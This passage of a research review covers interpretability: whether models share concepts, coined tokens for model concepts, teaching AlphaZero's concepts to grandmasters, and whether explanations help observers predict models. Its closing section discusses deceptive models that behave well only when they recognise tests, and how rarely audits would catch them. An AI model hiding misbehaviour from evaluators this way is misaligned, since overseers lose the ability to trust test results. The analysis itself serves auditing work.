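A common test uses pictures paired with captions. For each pair, researchers find the k nearest pictures according to a vision model and the k nearest captions according to a language model, and count how many pairs appear on both lists. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities.

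Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to agreement. One such measure, CKA, rises even for two unrelated models as the number of activation dimensions grows relative to the number of examples. Researchers also often report only the best-matching pair of layers, and the best score tends to rise by chance when there are more pairs to choose from. Two models with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing between pictures and captions many times and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

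After this correction, the trend towards global agreement largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which examples were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Chance has little effect on the neighbour measure, since two unrelated models are expected to share only k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours among n examples, or 1 per cent when k is 10 and n is 1,001.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes the negative half of this result. Shi, Han and colleagues show that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict without comparing any two models. When they used only a middle layer or the last layer, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

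Shi and colleagues also address a finding that neighbour agreement falls sharply on larger sets of examples. In a collection of 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog picture may be other dogs, while in a million they may be near-identical photographs of the same breed, so matching neighbours in the larger set requires much finer agreement. When the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set, agreement stayed nearly stable.

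*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests whether models agree beyond close neighbours by linking all the examples into the shortest possible tree. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two models shared were between nearest neighbours, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier one. The firmest result so far is therefore that models agree on which things are most alike. This would lead them to form similar groups, but they might not draw the boundaries in the same places.

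Similarity between models may also come from their design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 with each other on CKA, a measure of representational similarity, compared with 0.612 after training. Across models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, agreement was concentrated in how they processed the input and did not extend to how they turned it into an answer. Auditors care about both stages, and two models can process a problem similarly but compute the answer differently.

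### Do they agree with people?

Models that share concepts with each other may not share them with people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared language models with classic psychology data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models broadly reproduced the human categories but missed finer distinctions, especially how typical an item is of its category, as when people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. The models also compressed the items more efficiently than people do. The paper suggests that human categories may look inefficient because they have to be useful in many situations.

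Language models learn from human writing, so their broad agreement with us could be imitation. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's activations emerged during training. This is good evidence that a shared environment can produce shared concepts. However, chess is a small environment with fixed rules, and finding a concept in the activations doesn't show how AlphaZero uses it.

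### Coining words for a model's concepts

A third position is that the concepts differ, but people can narrow the gap by learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words (*neologisms*) for human concepts that models lack and for model concepts that people lack. They don't expect the gap to close as models improve, because a superhuman system will by definition do things that people don't yet understand.

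They argue for using words because a useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations but keeps enough to be informative, and because people can combine it with other words, as in "good but short". They also argue that a new word guards against assuming too much. Calling a neuron "sentiment" because it tracks something like sentiment suggests that researchers already understand it, whereas an unfamiliar name reminds them to check. They answer the objection that ordinary language can describe anything by saying that nobody could talk efficiently about houses if they had to define "house" every time.

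Their method adds one token to the model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new token with a preferred response and a rejected one. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the token is absent.

In the length experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. On new questions, the open model Gemma never met these limits when the prompt used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

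In the diversity experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the new word made Gemma's repeated answers differ by asking it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20 per cent even after 100 attempts. Adding the new word greatly increased that chance.

Both words communicate a human concept to the model. To communicate a model's concept to people, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the responses that Gemma rated highest. Gemma gave responses an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" plus this word, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" plus the word. When asked for a tiramisu recipe with the "not" version, Gemma refused, which fits the low ratings it often gave refusals. The difference in ratings is modest, but the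 example shows how a person might learn what a model rates as good.

A learned word names a category defined by outputs, because its meaning comes from the responses used in training. Learning a new word, unlike using the J-lens, isn't limited to concepts that already have a token. But the method doesn't explain what the word means. To find out, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried asking the model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

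They trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, then asked the model to describe or give synonyms for each one. To check an answer, they put it in the prompt in place of the learned word and measured the effect. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary responses and the training examples each version of the prompt closed.

| Concept | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym |
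|---|---|---|---|
| **One-sentence answers** | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| **Flattery** | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| **Wrong answers** | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Frequent use of "like"** | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| **Long answers** | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| **Average of all seven** | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked well on average, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them by summarising Gemma's replies to a questionnaire. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have relied on Gemma's frequent use of the word rather than on any statement about it. A description can therefore work even if it isn't based on the model's account of itself.

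Some synonyms made little sense to people but still worked. In an early test, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. This one is a small, direct example of two models sharing a meaning that people don't. It also shows how verbal readouts could mislead, since an auditor who read "lack" would be unlikely to think of brevity.

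*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new tokens on written definitions instead of example responses. This method again starts from a human concept, whose effect on the model's behaviour then has to be tested.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A harder test is whether people can learn a concept that only the machine has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in the chess program's activations. They had some reason to expect them, because in one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's own games spanned 8,269 dimensions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

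They selected concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. They looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and weaker lines. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.
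3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. It trained on some examples and faced new ones. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than directions from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

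Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive the last two steps.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

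| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Schut and colleagues admit they can't say exactly what unites the concept's examples, so the player may have learned something that still has no adequate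 description.

The sample is too small to estimate how well such teaching works, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. But the 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three times its standard error. Nearly half of the gain came from one player.

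The study also had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, although players at this level do that anyway. In their experiment with student networks, the networks learned more from a concept's own examples than from random positions. The evidence that these are distinct, teachable concepts is therefore stronger for networks than for people. Because the selection kept only concepts that another network could learn, the grandmasters' success can't show whether AlphaZero has other concepts that no person could learn.

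## Which abstractions help an observer predict the model?

In the AlphaZero study, a grandmaster's answer counted as correct only if it matched the program's move, so the puzzles measured how well people could predict the program. Researchers can test any explanation of a model this way. A good explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do when the input changes, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*.

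### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Suppose we replace "kill" with "stop" in the question about a Python process. An observer who has read that the model reacts to the word "kill" will expect the refusal to disappear, but one who has read only that the model refuses harmful requests has no reason to expect the edit to matter. We can check the first observer's prediction by running the new question.

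Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into two measures for written explanations. People read a model's answer and its explanation, then infer how it would answer related questions. *Precision* is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers, excluding questions the explanation doesn't settle. If an explanation settles six of ten questions and five of the six inferences are right, its precision is 83 per cent. *Generality* measures how varied the settled questions are, so "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork".

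An explanation can fail because its reader can't use it, as with a printout of the weights, or because it doesn't match the model. Chen and colleagues give an example of a mismatch. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that most Moroccans are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. The explanation is clear and factually correct. It would lead a reader to expect another "yes" when GPT-4 is asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answered "no".

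The test therefore measures usability and faithfulness together, but only faithfulness to the model's behaviour, not to its internal method. The rule about subtracting 12 would pass for the clock-arithmetic network, even though the network uses a different method.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated. The models' explanations had a precision of about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions. A more lasting result is that the explanations' precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with people's ratings of their plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not help anyone predict it.

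### What the reader already knew

A predictor might do well without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has it guess twice. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. It then gets the explanation and guesses again. The gain in accuracy, called *uplift*, measures how much the explanation helped.

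Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use language models in place of human participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this for concept-based explanations of text classifiers. A language model reads about the task and sees some of the classifier's predictions with the concepts behind them, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. The language models gave consistent rankings of concept-extraction methods.

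A follow-up paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the stand-ins mostly ignored the explanations and classified the texts themselves. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet stand-ins that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations raised these scores only a little.

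Poor concepts did not visibly lower scores. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method represented "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had a mean score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that simply named the hidden class, such as "surgeon", and it beat every real method despite containing no information about how the classifier works. Real explanations helped most with labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to test it on behaviour that a well-informed reader would not already expect.

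### Finding surprising behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find such behaviour and test its causes. For their evaluation, it worked in four steps:

1. The model under study answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30 per cent of the time. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for detecting each behaviour.
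3. An investigating agent edited the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. For each edit, it collected 30 new answers and measured how often the behaviour occurred.
4. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model, was prompted to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, so Gemma seems to have relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

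Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims that fell in between. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit was true. The wide gap between the two thresholds limits the effect of chance, since a rate near 50 per cent measured from 30 answers has a standard error of about 9 points.

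The false claims are not easy to spot, because each came from an edit that the investigating agent had thought worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. They labeled every claim true or false from a measured outcome rather than trusting the agent's written explanations.

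### Three tools, no uplift

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

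| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when they varied the number of tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, without success.

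The predictor did use the autoencoder's descriptions. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its advice if the prompt required the chatbot to reply in natural language. The descriptions didn't mention that MiniLM can't generate text, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma gave the same advice after the edit, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

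In another case, Gemma looked up a video channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. It therefore lowered its probability for the true claim, that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

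The natural language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on claims where the edit had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on claims where it did, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### The missing link

The tools' outputs nearly always described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among 479 claims whose edit mattered, a judge model found only three (0.6 per cent) for which the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other. The figure rose to 1.2 per cent when the judge read the descriptions for every token rather than only those the predictor had chosen.

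Weaker hints were common, appearing for 47 per cent of the claims whose edit had an effect, but they also appeared for 30 per cent of those whose edit had none. Adding these hints to a prediction based on the conversation alone improved the score by 0.001.

A description of the random-number function could mention the parameter names and the range 2 to 9 without indicating that new names would change the answer. The label of a sparse feature often also fails to show how the output would change, because it usually comes from the inputs that activate the feature. An output-defined description would include what depends on the state, but researchers generally have to intervene to find that out.

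Karvonen and colleagues banned interventions on both the prompt and the activations, because a predictor could use them to run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. The ban excludes steering and the swaps used in causal abstraction, so the result covers only three tools for reading activations. It is unclear whether activations lack the causal information or these tools fail to extract it. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

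The test is also a stand-in for harder problems. Anyone with access to Gemma can rename the parameters and observe the result. Interpretability tools matter more when no simple edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones, but a tool's performance on the easier questions might not predict its performance on the harder ones.

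The same kinds of tools have helped agents find behaviour that researchers planted by fine-tuning, as in AuditBench, a set of models trained to hide such behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is already in the text.

Defenders of these tools often value them for suggesting hypotheses rather than for choosing between hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the planned rhyme described earlier. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so their descriptions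 may have made the causes easier to guess.

Practice on past experiments helped weaker predictors. After training on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, two Qwen models came within 0.03 of Opus's score on new claims. Training a different model on the same claims worked as well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own behaviour. Training models to write explanations was less successful. Their explanations helped weak readers predict the outcomes but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

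### Predicting from causal variables

Researchers who do intervene have had better results on a narrower problem. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B's answers would be correct on unfamiliar inputs. One of their tasks was the name-completion task described earlier, with a variable that records whether the answer is the first name or the second. Their main method has four steps:

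1. Find where the model stores the variable, using distributed alignment search on familiar prompts.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with names from another language. Suppose it answers with the first name.
3. Copy the variable's value from that run into several familiar prompts that the model gets right. It should now answer each of them with the first name.
4. Use the success rate of these swaps as the score. A high rate suggests that the model solved the unfamiliar prompt by its usual method, so its answer is probably correct.

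They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained at the last token of the prompt to separate correct from incorrect answers. The table gives AUROC scores for three of their five tasks. In the price task, the model decides whether an item's price is between two limits.

| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Probe | Variable swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names** | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
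| **Names** | Another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| **Prices** | Familiar | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| **Prices** | Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| **Exam questions** | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| **Exam questions** | Distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe scored highest of the three on familiar price questions, but its score fell slightly below that of the model's confidence when the currency changed. It must have relied partly on patterns that go with correct answers only in the familiar format. The swaps gave the best predictions on eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar input, and their average score across all ten was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods.

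Their advantage was small on exam questions, which range from international law to algebra. These questions share no structure except the multiple-choice format, so researchers had a very incomplete algorithm to work with.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the causal variable and on the rest of the activation. For names from another language, the probe on the variable scored 0.806 and the other scored 0.541. When they reworded the prompts instead, the probe on the variable scored lower, at 0.665 against 0.749. Reading from a causal variable therefore helps in some cases but doesn't guarantee that predictions will carry over to new inputs.

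Variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally predicted the model's correctness better, until that accuracy approached 100 per cent. Some variables in early layers passed nearly every swap but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later makes a mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between variables with similar swap scores by how well they predict correctness. This gives researchers another check on the contrived maps that can score perfectly on swaps.

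The method can estimate whether the model's answer to a new input is right only after the model has answered, so it doesn't predict what the model will do. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained predicts which new inputs a proposed algorithm will fit. These results are evidence that causal variables stay faithful on unfamiliar inputs, but a program makes the prediction in both cases, so they don't show that people could use the variables.

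### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

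Participants did best when the explanation contained a rule they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct guess. The model wrote the explanations in prose, so the study doesn't show whether lists of concepts would work better.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on concepts. It reports two studies with 705 people in total. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent in one study and distinguished two species of sparrow in the other. Each person classified ten items, and those who had help used a model that was right on eight. Some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw which of six concepts it had detected, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and some of these could correct the concepts and watch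 the answer update.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76% | 73% |
| **Answer only** | 81% | 79% |
| **Answer and concepts** | 83% | 82% |
| **Answer and editable concepts** | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts were not significantly more accurate overall in either study than people who saw only the answer. Concepts helped with the emails that the model got wrong, where accuracy was 68 per cent with fixed concepts and 55 per cent with the answer alone. About a third of those who could edit the concepts never did. In the sparrow study, those who did were 86 per cent accurate, significantly more than the answer-only group, but they may also have been the most motivated.

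These participants judged emails and birds rather than predicting the model. Concepts can help someone notice a model's mistake without helping them predict its behavior in general. The studies also don't establish how many concepts people can handle. Bogani and colleagues chose six to limit the mental load, citing earlier work in which people found long lists impractical, but they did not test other numbers. Even the stand-in readers in *ConSim* saw a shortened list, because some methods produced 500 concepts.

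The evidence on unwarranted trust is mixed. Bogani and colleagues found no overall difference in trust between the groups that had a model's help. People who edited concepts were slightly less likely to think the system could beat a novice, perhaps because they had seen its errors.

In a smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw concepts but could not change them agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time, although it was right in only about 70 per cent of cases. Experts who could change the concepts agreed with its initial answer 66 per cent of the time and were more accurate. By contrast, editing concepts made lay participants agree with the model more, but improved their accuracy only when they worked with an inaccurate model.

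Other kinds of explanation can also encourage people to rely too much on a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies in which rules and examples led people to follow a model even when it was wrong. It also cites a survey that found user studies had inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

Sparse-feature labels have not yet been tested as directly with people. Two researchers checked the descriptions from Liu and colleagues by rating their plausibility. If the result from Chen and colleagues carries over, those ratings are a poor guide to whether the descriptions help people predict the model. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave participants 30 minutes with a news classifier, in a deliberately open-ended session, to look for features linked to its predictions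 and errors. To measure how much the labels help, a study would need to ask participants to predict the classifier's response to edited articles, with and without the labels.

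## Can behaviour alone identify a model's goal?

An observer can predict a model's answers without knowing its goal. An output-defined abstraction built from test prompts can't distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one that behaves well only when it seems to be under test. An observer who expects helpful answers will be right about both models during testing, but may be badly wrong about the deceptive one afterwards.

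### How many tests would it take?

Tests can distinguish the two models only if they include a prompt on which the models differ. Suppose the models differ on 1 prompt in 10,000, and an auditor draws test prompts at random from ordinary traffic. The probability that n tests all miss the difference is 0.9999ⁿ, which is still about 0.37 after 10,000 tests. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the difference at least once, the auditor needs n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 tests.

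| Difference appears on | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| **1 prompt in 1,000** | Under 0.01% | 3,000 |
| **1 prompt in 10,000** | 37% | 30,000 |
| **1 prompt in 1,000,000** | 99% | 3,000,000 |

A model that answers a million requests a day would meet the 1-in-10,000 case about 100 times daily.

These figures hold only if the model treats a test like any other prompt. If the deceptive model recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well on those, the difference appears on only 1 test in a million, and the auditor needs 3 million tests instead of 30,000. No number of tests is enough if it recognises them all. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks may not reveal strategic deception for this reason, and recommends comparing a model's behaviour under different incentives and levels of oversight.

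*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a behavioural test can only place a model in a class of policies that comply under the tested conditions. Such a test can't verify that the model is aligned in every context. The paper constructs an example of this problem with Llama 3. It still regards tests as informative about the conditions they cover.

An auditor can also intervene on a model's activations. Anthropic did this when it suppressed directions that represent awareness of being tested. But the auditor has to guess which interventions would make the two models behave differently.

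### Many rewards, one policy

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that this problem has a trivial solution. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it can explain any behaviour.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated how much ambiguity remains under ideal conditions: a finite, fully observable environment, unlimited data and a known rule linking the agent's rewards to its choices. They group two reward functions together if both would produce the same data. These groups amount to an abstraction of goals defined by outputs.

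One way to change a reward function without changing the best policy is *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a delivery robot can finish its job immediately for a reward of 1, or drive to a depot for no reward and finish there for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the trip through the depot is worth 0.9, so the robot finishes immediately. Now let Φ be 10 at the depot and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the depot pays 0.9 × 10 = 9, and finishing from there pays 1 − 10 = −9. The trip is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, as before. The new rewards seem to describe a robot that loves reaching the depot and hates leaving it, but it makes the same choices as the original.

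Shaping does no harm, because it preserves the best policies in every environment. Whether other ambiguities remain depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it always acts optimally, its behaviour shows only which actions are best, but if it makes mistakes, and makes worse mistakes less often, its behaviour also shows how much better one action is than another. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a standard model of this second kind of agent, only one ambiguity remains besides shaping: the rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change as long as their average stays the same.

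This second ambiguity can matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 for either outcome has the same average as one that gives −9 for X and 11 for Y, so the agent behaves the same way under both. If X has a probability of 0.9 in the new environment, the first function still averages 1, but the second averages −7. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

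Missing data are another problem. If an optimal agent never visits some states, we can infer almost nothing about the rewards there from its behaviour, except that visiting those states wouldn't have earned it more reward overall. Similarly, test results don't show a deceptive model's preferences about situations that never arise in testing.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the set of reward functions that fit a model's behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour can identify a reward function up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and the environment's transitions meet a certain condition. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. An auditor doesn't need to identify a single reward function if all the remaining candidates would lead to the same behaviour wherever people use the model.

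### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Agents act on beliefs as well as goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of blocking traffic might do the same.

Behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's goal and its beliefs without further assumptions, but if the goal is known, behaviour can reveal the beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to cure as many patients as possible. It knows that treatment B always works for patients with a certain gene variant and never for anyone else. A researcher gradually raises the share of patients with the variant, and the agent switches from treatment A to treatment B at 30 per cent. It must therefore believe that A cures 30 per cent of patients. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan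 Richens and Tom Everitt that generalises this method. If an agent with a known goal acts optimally under a large enough set of interventions, its choices almost always determine its causal model of everything that affects the goal.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how well an observer can predict an agent in an environment where no one has seen it act. Their main assumptions favour the observer:

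- The agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility.
- Its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.
- The observer can see the agent's inputs, its decisions and the resulting utility, but not its model.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for five equally common types of patient. Types 1 and 4 have the same blood pressure. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Two causal models fit all the training data but disagree about what happens next.

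| | A works for | B works for | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training, under either model** | 40% | 60% | B |
| **With the second drug, under model 1** | 20% | 80% | B |
| **With the second drug, under model 2** | 80% | 40% | A |

The models give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure doesn't change. No one has seen the other three types at the new level. Under model 1, B works for two of them and A for none, while under model 2, A works for all three and B for none. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict its choice.

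Bellot and colleagues also calculate how far the AI's preference could go in each direction. The lowest possible advantage of B over A in this example is

(0.4 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.4.

The first bracket covers patients who already had the new blood pressure. B worked for both types (40 per cent of all patients) and A for only one (20 per cent), so this bracket is 0.2. The second bracket is the share of patients without that blood pressure, because in the worst case A works for all of them and B for none. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had that blood pressure and the first bracket were still 0.2, the result would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. B would then be better under every possible model, and the observer could rule out A. Predictions about new conditions are therefore more reliable if those conditions were already common in training.

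If the observer and the agent know that some part of the environment will change but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.

The observer can infer even less if the agent's goal differs from the one being measured. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own idea of a healthy patient, which only partly matches the medical test that doctors use. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the AI's behaviour does not limit what its preferences could be in the new environment. If its idea agrees with the test at least 90 per cent of the time when the test shows a patient to be healthy, the lowest possible advantage of B is −0.64, on a scale whose minimum is −1. An auditor looking for a misaligned goal can't safely assume this agreement, because the auditor is trying to find out whether it is missing.

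Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to missing information about the agent's internal mechanisms, and show that knowing some of the agent's causal structure would tighten their bounds. This is a reason to look inside the model, but identifying human concepts there has its own difficulties.

### What a readout learns from human labels

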